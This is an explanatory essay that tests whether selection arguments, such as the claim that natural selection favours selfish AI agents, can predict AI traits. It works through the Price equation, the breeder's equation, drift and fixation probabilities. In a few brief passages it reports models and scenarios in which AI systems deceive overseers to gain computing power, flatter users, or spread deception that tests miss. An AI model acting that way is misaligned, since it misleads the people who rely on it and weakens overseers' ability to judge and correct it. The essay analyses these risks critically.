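# When selection pressure is strong enough to predict the traits of AI systems

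## What does it mean to say that selection favors a trait?

In natural selection, variants that leave more copies of themselves become more common over the generations. Several writers have applied this idea from biology to artificial intelligence, predicting that AI systems will come to have a trait because it gives them an advantage over their rivals. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that AI agents that promote their own spread at the expense of others will propagate faster than agents that hold back for the sake of humans. He concludes that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish.

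A trait here is any lasting property that can differ between systems, such as honesty or a taste for risk. A trait can give an advantage without becoming common. Population genetics, the mathematical study of how variants spread and disappear, describes the conditions under which an advantageous trait will end up in most systems.

### Three conditions and what they leave open

Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions: members of a population differ (variation), those differences are associated with different rates of survival and reproduction (differential fitness), and offspring resemble their parents (heredity). He defined heredity as a correlation in fitness between parent and offspring. Later versions, including his own, require only that the trait be heritable, and Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*,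 explains why that is enough. If tall individuals have more offspring and height is heritable, average height rises in the next generation, even if everyone in that generation then has the same number of children.

These conditions don't require genes. Lewontin pointed out that cultural inheritance would work as well as Mendelian inheritance. They also don't require competition for scarce resources. If two bacterial strains grow in more broth than they can use, the one that divides faster still becomes more common. The conditions can therefore, in principle, be applied to software.

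Fitness is the expected number of copies or descendants that a variant gets or, in looser settings, its expected gain in influence. It depends on the environment as much as on the variant. Lewontin reports a test-tube experiment in which an enzyme copied RNA molecules, including mutants that resisted a chemical inhibitor. With the inhibitor, the original RNA took 4.1 minutes to double and the mutant took 2.0. Without it, both took 1.0 minute. Starting from equal numbers, the mutant would therefore have about 107% more copies than the original by the time the original had doubled once with the inhibitor. The mutant's selection coefficient s, its proportional fitness advantage per generation, is about 1.07 with the inhibitor and zero without it.

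The three conditions are easy to meet. Hendrycks calls them "all that is needed for Darwinism to take hold" and argues that AI development meets them, since agents differ, new versions resemble old ones and some get copied more than others. This is hard to dispute. But meeting the conditions shows only that selection occurs, not how much change it produces. A variant with an advantage of one part in a billion meets them just as fully as one that doubles its share every round.

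Lewontin made a stronger claim in a 1985 restatement, which the textbook chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection* quotes: "Any trait for which the three principles apply may be expected to evolve." Godfrey-Smith collects counterexamples, including one he adapts from the philosopher Robert Brandon. Twelve individuals are split equally into three wealth classes, at 2, 1.67 and 1.33 units. Richer individuals have more children and wealth is strongly heritable, so all three principles apply. But some children end up poorer than their parents, and this downward movement is just large enough that the next generation again has four individuals in each class, so the distribution of wealth does not change.

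### The Price equation

To see how that can happen, we need an account of change that separates selection from other causes. Price (1970) published the first version of such an account, an equation for changes in gene frequencies, and noted that it could also be used outside genetics. If students' chances of passing a course depend on their IQ, the equation gives the difference in mean IQ between those who start it and those who pass. If the course also changes their IQ, the equation needs a second term.

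The derivation, as Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, sets it out, takes a few lines. Number the agents in a population i = 1, 2, … N. Agent i makes up a share qᵢ of the population (1/N if all count equally), has trait value zᵢ and leaves wᵢ copies. The mean trait value is z̄ = Σqᵢzᵢ and the mean number of copies is w̄ = Σqᵢwᵢ. In the next generation the copies of agent i make up the share

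q′ᵢ = qᵢwᵢ / w̄

and their trait values average zᵢ + Δzᵢ, where Δzᵢ is whatever changed in the copying. Subtract the old mean from the new one and regroup:

Δz̄ = Σq′ᵢ(zᵢ + Δzᵢ) − Σqᵢzᵢ = Σ(q′ᵢ − qᵢ)zᵢ + Σq′ᵢΔzᵢ

Put qᵢwᵢ/w̄ in place of q′ᵢ, and the two sums become

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

E stands for the average over the agents. Cov(w, z), the covariance, is the average of w times z minus the product of their averages. It is positive when agents with more of the trait tend to leave more copies. This first term measures selection, and the second, the transmission term, covers everything that makes copies differ from their originals.

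Suppose four agents each leave some number of copies, w. Two lack the trait (z = 0) and leave one copy each. The other two have it (z = 1), and one leaves one copy while the other leaves three. The average of w is 6/4 = 1.5 and the average of z is 1/2. The average of w times z is (0 + 0 + 1 + 3)/4 = 1, so the covariance is 1 − 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the selection term is 0.25/1.5 = 1/6. The share with the trait therefore rises from 1/2 to 2/3, which matches a direct count of four copies out of six.

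Suppose now that one of the trait-bearers' four copies loses the trait. The transmission term is then (−1/4)/1.5 = −1/6. Three of the six copies have the trait, the same proportion as in the original population. The trait-bearers left twice as many copies on average as the others, an advantage of 100%, but a loss rate of 25% was enough to cancel it.

The same arithmetic works for any numbers. If a share p of the population has the trait, the advantage is s, and a share u of the bearers' copies lose it while no other copies gain it, the trait stands still when

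u = s(1 − p)/(1 + s)

When a trait has a selective advantage of s = 0.01 and a frequency of p = 1/2, a loss rate of 0.5% is enough to cancel the effect of selection. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection*, argues that many problems in biology come down to this balance between selection and transmission. He opens with the biologist George Williams's suggestion that hereditary information should count as a gene only where the selection bias is several or many times its own rate of change. A habit that a language model loses with each retraining would fail Williams's test unless its advantage were very large.

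The Price equation follows from the definitions alone and is true of any two populations with a mapping from one to the other. Critics have compared it to telling a footballer that the way to win is to score more goals than the other side. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, accepts the comparison but replies that a beginner does need to know the aim of the game. He says that the equation defines selection, and that forecasting requires a further model with its own assumptions. Frank adds that, without such assumptions, the equation does not contain enough information to follow a population through several rounds. Hendrycks is therefore justified in using the equation to show that Darwinian reasoning extends beyond biology, but it does not support claims about which traits will prevail.

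It also does not explain why some agents left more copies. In the example, one agent with the trait left three copies and the other left one, so the trait alone cannot explain the difference, and luck may account for all of it. Gardner removes drift, the part of the change that comes from chance, by using the expected number of copies instead of the actual number. Even then, the successful agent may have left more copies because of some other property that happened to accompany the trait. Godfrey-Smith therefore counts a trait as evolving by natural selection only if differences in that trait helped cause the differences in reproduction.

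### The breeder's equation

Plant and animal breeders have long worked with a simpler formula that does make predictions:

R = h²S

The selection differential, S, is the mean trait value of the selected parents minus the mean of all candidates. The response, R, is the change in the mean from one generation to the next. Heritability, h², is the share of S that reappears in the offspring, so R = h²S. McClean (1997), in *Description of Quantitative Traits*, gives the example of a sunflower population that takes 100 days on average to flower. A breeder crosses two plants with a mean of 90 days, and the heritability is 0.2. Then S = −10 days, R = 0.2 × (−10) = −2 days, and the new population flowers after 98 days on average.

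Eight of the ten days of change were not inherited. In the Price equation, selection contributed −10 days and transmission +8. LibreTexts' *The Response to Phenotypic Selection* explains that selection changes the mean within a generation, and only the heritable part of that change carries over to the next. Suppose a developer trains many versions of a model and keeps those that score ten points above average on a test of honesty. If heritability were 0.2, the models built from them would average two points above the original average. The other eight points would have come from features of the selected versions, or of the test, that do not carry over.

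Predicting the effect of selection requires assuming, roughly, that offspring fall back towards the population mean by a fixed proportion and do not otherwise differ systematically from their parents. This assumption fails in Brandon's case, where heritability is about three quarters and the selection differential is about 0.11 units of wealth. The breeder's equation predicts a rise of about 0.08, but the true change is zero. Godfrey-Smith adds that outside genetics, heritability need not lie between zero and one. Offspring could systematically differ from their parents, and he thinks cultural inheritance may often work that way.

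### How developers train AI systems, and where selection might act

Most current AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behavior depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) sets those numbers. The training program runs the network on a sample of data, measures the error, calculates which direction to change each parameter to reduce that error, and moves all the parameters a small step in those directions. It repeats this many times with new samples.

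In reinforcement learning (RL), the system takes an action, such as making a move in a game or writing an answer, and then a scoring rule or a judge assigns a reward. Training adjusts the parameters so that actions followed by higher reward become more likely. An action the system never tries earns no reward, so training has nothing to strengthen.

Fine-tuning is further training of a network that has already been through a long first round. It usually uses a smaller, more carefully chosen dataset, and the training signal can be error on examples, reward, or both. Developers use it to turn a general text predictor into an assistant that behaves in particular ways. Because fine-tuning starts from the existing parameters, much of the earlier network remains.

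People dispute whether gradient descent is a form of selection. The essay *Optimisation* lists gradient descent on Atari games as a selective process, alongside bacteria developing antibiotic resistance. One reader objected that gradient descent has no pool of candidates and rejects none; another replied that the possible small steps could be treated as the candidates. Under the Price equation, the objection is sound. A population of one network has no variation, so the covariance is zero and all the change between steps counts as transmission. Treating the possible steps as a population can restore a selection term, but the argument is then about steps, and a conclusion about a trait such as deceptiveness needs a further premise connecting steps to traits.

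Selection on AI is said to act in four places, one of which is inside training. It may also act between model generations, when developers reuse the designs, data and methods behind their more successful models. Hendrycks counts this reuse as heredity even when each new network starts from scratch. The reuse is essential because a developer who trains ten versions and deletes nine has only culled them, and on Godfrey-Smith's account culling is at most part of evolution until something reproduces.

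Firms and their products also compete. Customers and investors do much of the selecting, and many traits are passed on through imitation. In Hendrycks's example, Microsoft retired Internet Explorer and built its successor, Edge, on the same underlying technology as its rival Chrome. The last place selection can act is a population of agents that copy themselves. A generation of these agents is one act of copying, which might take minutes, whereas a generation of models is one development cycle and a generation inside training might be a single update.

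An advantage in one of these places may be a handicap in another. Lewontin describes a mutant of the mould *Aspergillus* in which abnormal hereditary particles crowd out the normal ones inside the cell, although a fungus with only abnormal particles dies. Selection among particles favors the abnormal ones while selection among fungi works against them, and the mixture persists. Similarly, a trait that earns reward in training could lose customers for the product.

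### What a selection argument must supply

Inferring "AI systems will have X" from "X gives an advantage" therefore requires at least rough estimates of five quantities, all for the same setting.

1. The size of the advantage, as a selection coefficient s or, for a trait that comes in degrees, a selection differential S. To write that selfish agents "outperform" others fixes neither.
2. The effective number of competitors, because chance matters more among five developers than among five million independent agents. This can be far below the head count. Ten thousand running copies of one model, which its developer replaces all at once, amount to about one competitor.
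3. The number of generations, with a statement of what counts as one. Godfrey-Smith notes that two types can each leave exactly two offspring and still diverge, if one of them does so faster.
4. The available variation. Price showed that the covariance equals the slope of fitness on the trait multiplied by the variance of the trait, so where every system is alike the selection term is zero, however useful a different system would have been.
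5. The fidelity of inheritance, as a heritability or as a rate of loss like u above.

With AI, who or what does the selecting affects how long an advantage lasts. Biologists can often ignore this question. Godfrey-Smith considers the distinction between natural and artificial selection theoretically unimportant, and the Blackmon Lab's guide *Selection in Evolution* treats domestication as ordinary selection with human preference in place of ecological fitness. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models programs that write their own successors while people decide how much computing power each line of descent receives. That allocation is the program's fitness, and people may base it on measured performance at a task or on their own judgment. Harris finds that selection also increases deception when a program can gain computing power by seeming more useful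 than it is.

His model describes controlled breeding, in which people choose which systems get copied. In uncontrolled evolution, systems copy themselves and nobody chooses. The Price equation covers both. However, a drought kills the same plants whether or not anyone likes the result, while a developer who dislikes a spreading trait can change the criterion for copying before the next round, if the trait shows up in something the developer measures.

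## How large must an advantage be to outweigh chance?

An advantage of 1% may decide a trait's future or make almost no difference, depending on how much of the change in a population comes from luck. Biologists have had a simple model for comparing the effects of advantage and luck since about 1930.

### The Wright-Fisher model

The Wright-Fisher model, named after the geneticists Sewall Wright and Ronald Fisher, describes a population of N members, a share p of whom carry variant A. The population is haploid, meaning that each member has a single copy of its hereditary information, as a bacterium does and a piece of software would. Each carrier of A has a weight of 1 + s, and every other member has a weight of 1. The next generation consists of copies of N members drawn at random, with replacement, in proportion to these weights. The copies replace the old generation, and the process repeats.

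Each draw picks a carrier of A with probability

p̃ = (1 + s)p / (1 + sp)

If neither variant has an advantage (s = 0) and five of ten members are carriers, making the next generation is like tossing a fair coin ten times. Exactly five heads come up only 24.6% of the time, so the mix changes about three times in four. If six heads come up, the following generation is like ten tosses of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, and nothing pulls the share back towards a half. For a share p among N members, the typical change in one generation is √(p(1 − p)/N). Starting from a half, that is 16 percentage points with ten members and half a percentage point with 10,000.

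A's share stops wandering only when every member carries A or none does, because there is then only one variant left to draw. If A has no advantage, its expected share stays at its starting value, p. The average share across many populations therefore also stays at p, and since each population ends at either 1 or 0, a fraction p of them must end at 1. A neutral variant that starts as one copy among N therefore has a 1/N chance of fixation, which means that every member carries it.

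### The fixation probability

Kimura (1962), in *On the Probability of Fixation of Mutant Genes in a Population*, gave a general formula for variants that do have an advantage. Call the chance of eventual fixation u(p). In each generation selection moves the share by about sp(1 − p) on average, and the random draws add a variance of p(1 − p)/N. Since u(p) already takes every possible future into account, its expected value can't change from one generation to the next. For small changes this requires

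sp(1 − p)u′ + [p(1 − p)/2N]u″ = 0

The factor p(1 − p) cancels, leaving u″ = −2Ns·u′. With u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1, the solution is u(p) = (1 − e^(−2Nsp))/(1 − e^(−2Ns)). For a single new copy, p = 1/N, and the chance of fixation is

(1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−2Ns))

Kimura's own formula has 4Ns in place of 2Ns because he was writing about diploid organisms, which carry two copies of each gene. The numerator is the same. N individuals then hold 2N copies, so a new variant starts at a frequency of 1/(2N), which is also its chance of taking over if it is neutral.

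The table applies the haploid formula to three new copies: one with a 1% advantage, one with a 1% disadvantage, and one that is neutral.

| Members (N) | Neutral | 1% advantage | 1% handicap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 10.9% | 9.1% |
| 100 | 1% | 2.3% | 0.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 2.0% | 4 in 100 billion |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 2.0% | effectively zero |

In a population of 10,000, the advantage makes a variant about 200 times as likely to reach fixation as it would be by chance alone. In a population of ten, it raises the probability from 10% to 10.9%, and a variant with an equal disadvantage does nearly as well. Predicting the outcome from the advantage alone would be only slightly more accurate than guessing in the smaller population.

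When the product Ns is far below 1, the formula gives roughly 1/N, the neutral chance. When Ns is far above 1, it gives roughly 2s, however large the population. Selection is therefore effective when s is well above 1/N. When s = 1/N, as in the second row, selection and chance both matter.

Even in the largest population, the favored variant disappears 98% of the time. A single carrier leaves 1.01 copies on average but has a 36.4% chance of leaving none, against 36.8% for a neutral carrier. The advantage has little effect until there are enough copies for good and bad luck to average out. In a population of 10,000, a variant with s = 0.01 needs about 35 copies to have an even chance of fixation and about 150 to have a 95% chance. So even if a trait would benefit an AI system, the first system to have it is likely to leave no lasting descendants, and the trait may need to arise dozens of times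 before it spreads and lasts.

Kimura's formula assumes a small and steady advantage. In *A universal scaling law determines time reversibility and steady state of substitutions*, Manhart, Haldane and Morozov (2012) compared the formula with a simulated population of 1,000 and found that the results diverged noticeably at larger advantages. For a variant that leaves twice as many copies as its rivals in a large population, the formula gives an 86% chance of fixation, but the true figure in the Wright-Fisher model is about 80%. This error is small compared with the uncertainty about s in most arguments about AI.

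Chance matters much more when an advantage varies over time. Suppose that a variant makes up 1% of a very large population and has an average advantage of 1%, but that the advantage varies randomly by about 30 percentage points either way between generations. By Kimura's calculation, the variant has about a 3% chance of taking over, whereas with a constant 1% advantage it would be practically certain to do so. Customers' tastes and developers' tests both change often, so a varying advantage may fit AI better than a constant one.

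### Why a large population can behave like a small one

The N in these formulas is the number of members in an idealized population. For a real population, biologists replace N with the effective population size, Ne, which is the size of the Wright-Fisher population whose shares would fluctuate as much. Fruit of Preterition's *Natural Selection*, a mathematical blog post, gives three reasons why Ne is usually below the head count: some members leave far more descendants than others, population size rises and falls, and populations split into partly separate groups.

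Unequal reproduction can let chance outweigh a small advantage. Suppose that in every generation of 1,000 agents, ten lucky ones leave 100 copies each and the other 990 leave none. Each variant's share of the next generation then equals its share among those ten, so the effective population size (Ne) is about 10. A new variant with a 1% advantage has a 0.11% chance of fixation, compared with 0.10% for a neutral one. If all 1,000 agents reproduced on equal terms, the advantageous variant would have a 2% chance.

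When a population's size rises and falls quickly, its effective size (Ne) is the harmonic mean of its sizes in each generation, which gives small values the most weight. A population that has 1,000 members in nine generations and ten in the tenth has a mean size of 901 but an Ne of about 92.

*A Comparative Analysis of Long-Term Effective Population Sizes Across Eukaryotes* (Lewin and Eyre-Walker, 2026) estimated effective population size (Ne) for 120 species by comparing each species' genetic diversity with its mutation rate. The estimates ranged from 12,500 for the green monkey to 88 million for a single-celled pond organism. Ne was only loosely related to abundance, and a species with ten times the population had, on average, 1.23 times the Ne. The human estimate was about 20,000, although there are more than eight billion people. These long-term estimates reflect the distant past, when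 there were far fewer humans, so they don't measure how strongly drift acts today. Still, they give reason not to infer the strength of selection from the number of running AI agents.

Chance can also favor one variant over another. In a model by the biologist John Gillespie, which Manhart and colleagues simulated, a variant's fitness is its mean number of offspring minus the variance of that number divided by N, the population size. Suppose a risky variant has a mean of 1.02 and a variance of 3, while a steady one has a mean and variance of 1. In a population of 10,000, the risky variant is fitter, at 1.02 against 1.00. In a population of 50, the steady variant is fitter, at 0.98 against 0.96. *Eco-evolutionary dynamics for finite populations and the noise-induced reversal of selection* (Bhat and Guttal, 2024) describes similar reversals in models where some members produce a shared good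 at their own expense and others use it without contributing. The free riders should take over an infinite population, but the producers can win in finite populations of fluctuating size. Predictions that selection will favor selfish or reckless systems usually assume an infinite population.

### Slightly harmful variants

Kimura argued in 1968 that most genetic changes that spread through a species have no effect on fitness. Tomoko Ohta modified this in 1973 with the nearly neutral theory, which holds that many mutations have small harmful effects, with s near 1/Ne, and that their chance of becoming fixed depends on population size. By the haploid formula, a mutation that lowers fitness by one part in 10,000 becomes fixed about 31% as often as a neutral one when Ne is 10,000, but practically never when Ne is 100,000.

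In *The rate and molecular spectrum of mutation are selectively maintained in yeast*, Liu and Zhang (2021) ran an experiment close to the table's ten-member case. They grew 96 lines of yeast for about 1,500 generations and cut each line down to a single cell 80 times, which kept Ne at about 10. They had also disabled a DNA repair gene so that mutations would arise faster. Most mutations in yeast probably change fitness by 1% or less, and selection rarely acted on them. By the end, the lines grew 41% more slowly on average than the strain they came from.

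Evidence from wild species supports the same conclusion, but more weakly. Lewin and Eyre-Walker measured the ratio of diversity in DNA that alters proteins to diversity in DNA that does not. A high ratio suggests that selection is failing to remove slightly harmful variants. Across all the species with data, they found no significant relationship between this ratio and effective population size (Ne) until they accounted for the difference between sexual and asexual species. Ne and reproductive mode together explained 26% of the variation in the ratio.

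### The drift barrier

The evolutionary biologist Michael Lynch used the same reasoning to explain why mutation rates differ between species. Most mutations that affect fitness are harmful, so selection should keep lowering the mutation rate, but each reduction leaves less to gain from the next. According to *The Evolutionary Interplay of Somatic and Germline Mutation Rates*, Lynch estimated that in a sexual species, a gene that raises the mutation rate has a disadvantage roughly equal to the fitness lost to the extra mutations it causes in one generation. If it causes one extra harmful mutation per hundred offspring and each lowers fitness by 1%, the disadvantage is 0.0001, and selection can't reliably remove the gene unless Ne is well above 10,000. Lynch used the term "drift barrier" for the point at which improvement stalls.

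The hypothesis predicts lower mutation rates in species with larger Ne. de Manuel, Przeworski and colleagues (2026), in *What sets the mutation rate of a cell type in an animal*, report that rates per generation are 100 to 1,000 times higher in vertebrates than in single-celled eukaryotes, which have a much larger Ne. *Mutation Rate and Effective Population Size of the Model Cooperative Bacterium Myxococcus* found that Ne accounted for 82% of the variation in mutation rate among 21 species of bacteria. The slope of −0.72 implies that a tenfold larger Ne goes with about a fifth of the mutation rate. Sung, Ackerman and colleagues (2016), in *Evolution of the Insertion-Deletion Mutation Rate Across the Tree of Life*, found an inverse relationship in 14 species for mutations that add or remove stretches of DNA.

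Part of this correlation may come from how biologists estimate Ne. They usually divide genetic diversity by the mutation rate, so overestimating the rate means underestimating Ne. The pattern is also much weaker among animals. *What Determines Levels of Mitochondrial Genetic Diversity in Birds?* points out that mutation rates in multicellular species vary about tenfold, while Ne varies by several orders of magnitude. One possible explanation, discussed by de Manuel and colleagues, is that animals with a small Ne tend to live longer, and a gene that adds mutations every year does more damage before a long-lived animal reproduces. Stronger selection against the gene could then offset the stronger drift.

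Liu and Zhang raise a more serious objection. They calculated the barrier for nine species and found that all nine had mutation rates above it. The human rate was about 19 times the predicted minimum and the yeast rate more than 3,000 times. They also measured the mutation rate in 44 of their yeast lines. If yeast had been at the barrier, nearly all random changes should have raised the rate. It had risen significantly in 19 lines but fallen significantly in 13, by at least half in ten of those. They conclude that selection holds the rate at an intermediate level, perhaps because accurate copying takes time and energy.

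Drift seems to limit what selection can achieve across very large differences in Ne, but it doesn't reliably predict where a particular trait will settle. Lynch also argued that a small Ne allows genomes to grow, because selection can't remove slightly harmful extra DNA. *Did Genetic Drift Drive Increases in Genome Complexity?* notes that in his data a measure based on Ne explained 66% of the variation in genome size. Lewin and Eyre-Walker found a similar correlation, but it vanished when they accounted for the resemblance between related species. AI companies that borrow each other's methods aren't independent cases either, so correlations across them call for similar caution.

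### Where a population ends up

Fixation probabilities describe one variant at a time. Sella and Hirsh (2005), in *The application of statistical physics to evolutionary biology*, worked out where a population will be after a very long series of such contests. They assumed that mutations are rare enough for each to spread or disappear before the next arises, so that the population moves from one uniform state to another. At equilibrium, if mutation alone favors no genotype, the probability of finding the population with genotype i is proportional to its fitness raised to a power:

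P(i) ∝ fᵢ^ν

They derived this law for the Moran model, in which one member at a time dies and a copy of another replaces it. In that model, ν = N − 1. Manhart and colleagues showed that the law also holds to a good approximation in the Wright-Fisher model, with ν = 2(N − 1).

The exponent arises because, at equilibrium, the population switches from genotype A to genotype B as often as it switches back. If B is r times as fit as A, then in the Moran model a single B among A's is r^(N−1) times as likely to take over as a single A among B's. The population must therefore spend r^(N−1) times as long at B for the switches to be equally frequent. Harmful replacements are then as frequent as beneficial ones, which Sella and Hirsh note contradicts a basic tenet of the nearly neutral theory.

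Suppose one genotype is 1% fitter than each of 1,000 alternatives. In a Moran population of ten, the best genotype is only 1.09 times as likely as any one alternative, and the population has it just 0.1% of the time because there are so many alternatives. In a population of 1,000, it is about 21,000 times as likely as any one alternative, and the population has it 95% of the time. We can therefore expect selection to produce the best available strategy only if the population is large enough for that strategy's advantage to outweigh the number of strategies that are almost as good, and if conditions stay the same long enough for the population to reach equilibrium. Such stable conditions are hard to imagine in AI at present.

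### What plays the part of drift in AI?

A developer's models may spread because it raised money shortly before a market crash, or because a phone maker signed a distribution deal with it for reasons unrelated to how the models behave. Jeler, in *Two kinds of drift?*, calls this kind of chance circumstantial drift. His example is a pasture of brown and yellow snails, where cows trample some of the snails regardless of color. But if the phone maker chose the assistant because it flattered people during the demonstration, the deal is part of selection for flattery. Jeler contrasts circumstantial drift with drift that arises because a useful trait only improves the odds. For example, a more persuasive assistant will win more customers on average but can still lose the contract that would have kept its developer in business.

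Random seeds are harder to classify. A seed is the number that determines the random choices in a training run, such as the starting parameters and the order of the data. Two runs that differ only in their seeds can produce models that behave differently, so seeds create variation, much as mutation does. Drift occurs when a developer later keeps one of the runs for reasons unrelated to that difference. Noise within gradient descent and the sampling of model-written training data are separate sources of chance.

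The threshold is high because there are only a handful of frontier developers. If five compete on equal terms and a generation is one round of copying each other's methods, the threshold, 1/Ne, is 0.2. A practice that gives its first adopter a 20% advantage per round then has about a 38% chance of spreading to all five, compared with 20% for a practice that makes no difference.

These figures assume that reproduction works like a lottery in which quality slightly improves the odds. The assumption fails when someone measures quality directly and selects on the result. A developer who ranks ten candidate models and copies only the best makes s enormous, because the winner leaves all the copies even if it is only 1% better. Chance then enters through measurement error. Suppose one model answers 81% of all possible questions correctly and another 80%, and each takes a test of 1,000 randomly chosen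 questions. The better model will score higher about 71% of the time. With 10,000 questions each, it will do so about 96% of the time, so a longer test reduces the role of chance, as a larger population does in biology.

For traits that the test does not measure, picking a single winner has the opposite effect. Copying a model copies all of its traits, as in an asexual species, and Lewin and Eyre-Walker found that selection against harmful variants is weaker in asexual species than in sexual ones with the same Ne. One reason they suggest is that when a successful mutation spreads, the rest of its genome spreads with it. If three of the ten candidates deceive their users and deception does not affect the test score, there is a 30% chance that every model in the next generation will be deceptive.

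## How many generations does selection need?

Once a variant with an advantage is common enough that chance is unlikely to eliminate it, a simple formula gives the number of generations it needs to take over. The number is often large, so anyone making a selection argument has to state how long a generation lasts and how long the advantage will hold.

### The time a variant takes to spread

The calculation is easiest in odds. If carriers make up a share p of the population, the odds that a randomly chosen member is a carrier are p/(1 − p), so a share of 1% means odds of 1 to 99. Carriers leave 1 + s copies for every copy the others leave, which multiplies the odds by 1 + s each generation. To rise from 1% to 99%, the odds must go from 1/99 to 99, a factor of 99 × 99 = 9,801. Setting (1 + s)^t equal to 9,801 and solving for t, the number of generations, gives

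t = ln(9,801) / ln(1 + s)

| Advantage per generation (s) | Generations from 1% to 99% | Years at four generations a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9,195 | about 2,300 |
| 1% | 924 | 231 |
| 10% | 96 | 24 |
| 100% | 13 | about 3 |

For a small advantage s, a variant takes roughly 9.2/s generations to go from 1% to 99% of the population, so a variant with a tenth of the advantage takes ten times as long. The variant spreads slowly at first and again near the end. With a 10% advantage, it needs 25 generations to get from 1% to 10%, then 46 to reach 90%, then another 25 to reach 99%.

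Biologists also use the relationship in reverse, to estimate s from a record of frequencies. *The genetic architecture and spatiotemporal dynamics of adaptation across human‐modified landscapes* explains that the change in log odds per unit of time approximates s when selection is strong relative to drift. Suppose AI products with some trait went from 5% of a large market to 20% in four quarters. Their odds would have risen 4.75-fold, or about 48% per quarter. This growth would reflect the advantage of the products as a whole, and the trait might have contributed little to it.

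The formula leaves out chance, so it isn't much use for very small populations. Among five equally successful developers who copy one another at random, one practice usually displaces the rest in fewer than ten rounds.

### What counts as a generation of AI?

Hendrycks argues that evolution depends on the number of generations, not absolute time, and that "millions or billions of AI generations could pass" in a human lifetime. Over 80 years, a million generations means one every 42 minutes, and a billion means one every two and a half seconds. He makes the claim in a scenario he labels hypothetical, where AI systems rewrite their own code up to thousands of times an hour.

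Whether the claim holds depends on the unit. The paces in this table are illustrative.

| One generation is | Assumed pace | Generations in 80 years | Time for a 10% advantage to spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| One optimizer step (a single update of a network's parameters) | a million in three months | 320 million | 13 minutes |
| One round of self-training | one a day | 29,000 | three months |
| One model release | four a year | 320 | 24 years |
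| One act of copying by an agent | one every ten minutes | 4.2 million | 16 hours |

The number of optimizer steps easily reaches the millions, but the last column has no clear meaning for them because a single network in training is not a population.

In self-training, a model writes many answers, a person or a program keeps the best, and the developer trains the model on those. Even at one round an hour, a developer could run only about 700,000 rounds in 80 years, but a strict filter can change the model's answers in far fewer. If answers in a certain style are twice as likely to pass, and the model reproduces the mix it trains on, that style will go from 1% of answers to 99% in 13 rounds.

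Developers release models far too slowly to produce the number of generations claimed. A developer that released a model every two weeks would release 2,080 in 80 years, and a 10% advantage would still need almost four years to spread. Hendrycks's example of evolving software is the web browser, which he says changes weekly. That would be about 4,200 generations in a lifetime. These figures may be too high, because several products released in one year can come from the same trained network, which makes them siblings rather than successive generations.

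Agents that copy themselves could go through millions of generations if their copies make further copies. If a company starts a million copies of one file, they all belong to a single generation.

Shorter generations also don't speed up evolution if the advantage shrinks with them. Suppose a trait brings an agent 10% more income per month, and agents spend their income on copying themselves. If they copy once a month, the trait needs 96 months to spread. If they copy every ten minutes, a month contains about 4,400 generations, but the advantage per generation is only about 0.002%, so the trait still needs 96 months. Hendrycks's point that generations matter more than time holds only where the advantage comes from the copying itself, as with an agent that persuades more people to install it each time it tries.

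Drift would also swamp an advantage of 0.002% unless the effective population were well above 50,000.

### How strong is selection in nature?

The first row of the first table resembles what biologists used to expect. *Fluctuating selection* (Bell, 2010) quotes an older estimate that a variant with a 0.1% advantage would need nearly 5,000 generations to spread from 1% to 50% of a population. Bell writes that biologists used to assume advantages of a fraction of 1%, but have since come to accept that 10% is not unusual.

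Much of the evidence concerns traits that vary by degree, such as body size. Kingsolver, Hoekstra and colleagues (2001), in *The strength of phenotypic selection in natural populations*, collected more than 2,500 estimates of selection from 63 field studies. Their main measure was the selection gradient, the change in relative fitness that goes with an increase of one standard deviation in the trait. (A standard deviation measures how far individuals typically lie from the average.) The median gradient was 0.16, ignoring the direction of selection, so an individual one standard deviation above average would differ in fitness from an average one by about 16%. They concluded that strong directional selection was uncommon. They also warned that most studies had fewer than 135 individuals, too few to detect selection of this size reliably.

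Hereford, Hansen and Houle (2004), in *Comparing Strengths of Directional Selection*, thought selection of this size was far from weak. Two animals four standard deviations apart in the trait would differ by 0.64 in relative fitness, where the population average is 1. They preferred to measure the effect of a proportional change in the trait, because the gradient for fitness itself is then always 1. The median gradient in the 38 studies they could use was 0.54, about half that of fitness itself.

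Sampling error accounted for part of that figure. Even if a trait has no effect on fitness, estimates from small samples scatter above and below zero, and ignoring the signs makes them all look like selection. Correcting for this brought the median down to about 0.3. Hereford and his coauthors still doubted that it was typical. The average study covered 3.5 traits, and they couldn't see how a population could sustain such strong selection on even 50. Researchers may choose traits and places where they expect strong selection, and journals may prefer to publish positive results. In *Synthetic analyses of phenotypic selection in natural populations*, Kingsolver, Diamond and colleagues (2012) add that the largest values on the proportional scale belong to traits that vary little relative to their mean. They see no biological reason for this and suspect that it results from the scale itself.

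Hereford's group obtained a corrected median gradient of 0.06 on the standard-deviation scale, compared with 0.16 in the 2001 review. Multiplying a gradient by heritability gives the expected response in standard deviations per generation. With a heritability of 0.5, which Bell gives as the average in natural populations, a typical trait should move by one standard deviation in roughly 12 to 33 generations, a change one biologist could observe in a bird that breeds every year.

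### Why wild populations often stay the same

Biologists who have watched for that long often see much less change than the breeder's equation predicts, or none, which they call the paradox of stasis. In a ten-year study of snow voles in the Alps, heavier animals survived better and had more young, and mass was heritable. According to *Bigger Is Fitter?*, the equation predicted a gain of 0.17 grams a year, but average mass didn't change significantly over about eight generations, and the genetic contribution to it declined. Gauzere, Pemberton and colleagues (2022), in *Maternal effects do not resolve the paradox of stasis in birth weight*, found no genetic change in the birth weight of wild red deer, although heavier calves had an advantage and the trait was heritable.

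One explanation is that something else caused both the trait and the success, so the trait itself was not selected. An animal with a good territory may grow large and also raise many young. Larger animals then have more offspring, but the offspring inherit neither the territory nor the extra size. Likewise, a developer's wealth may explain why its models are both unusually polite and unusually widespread.

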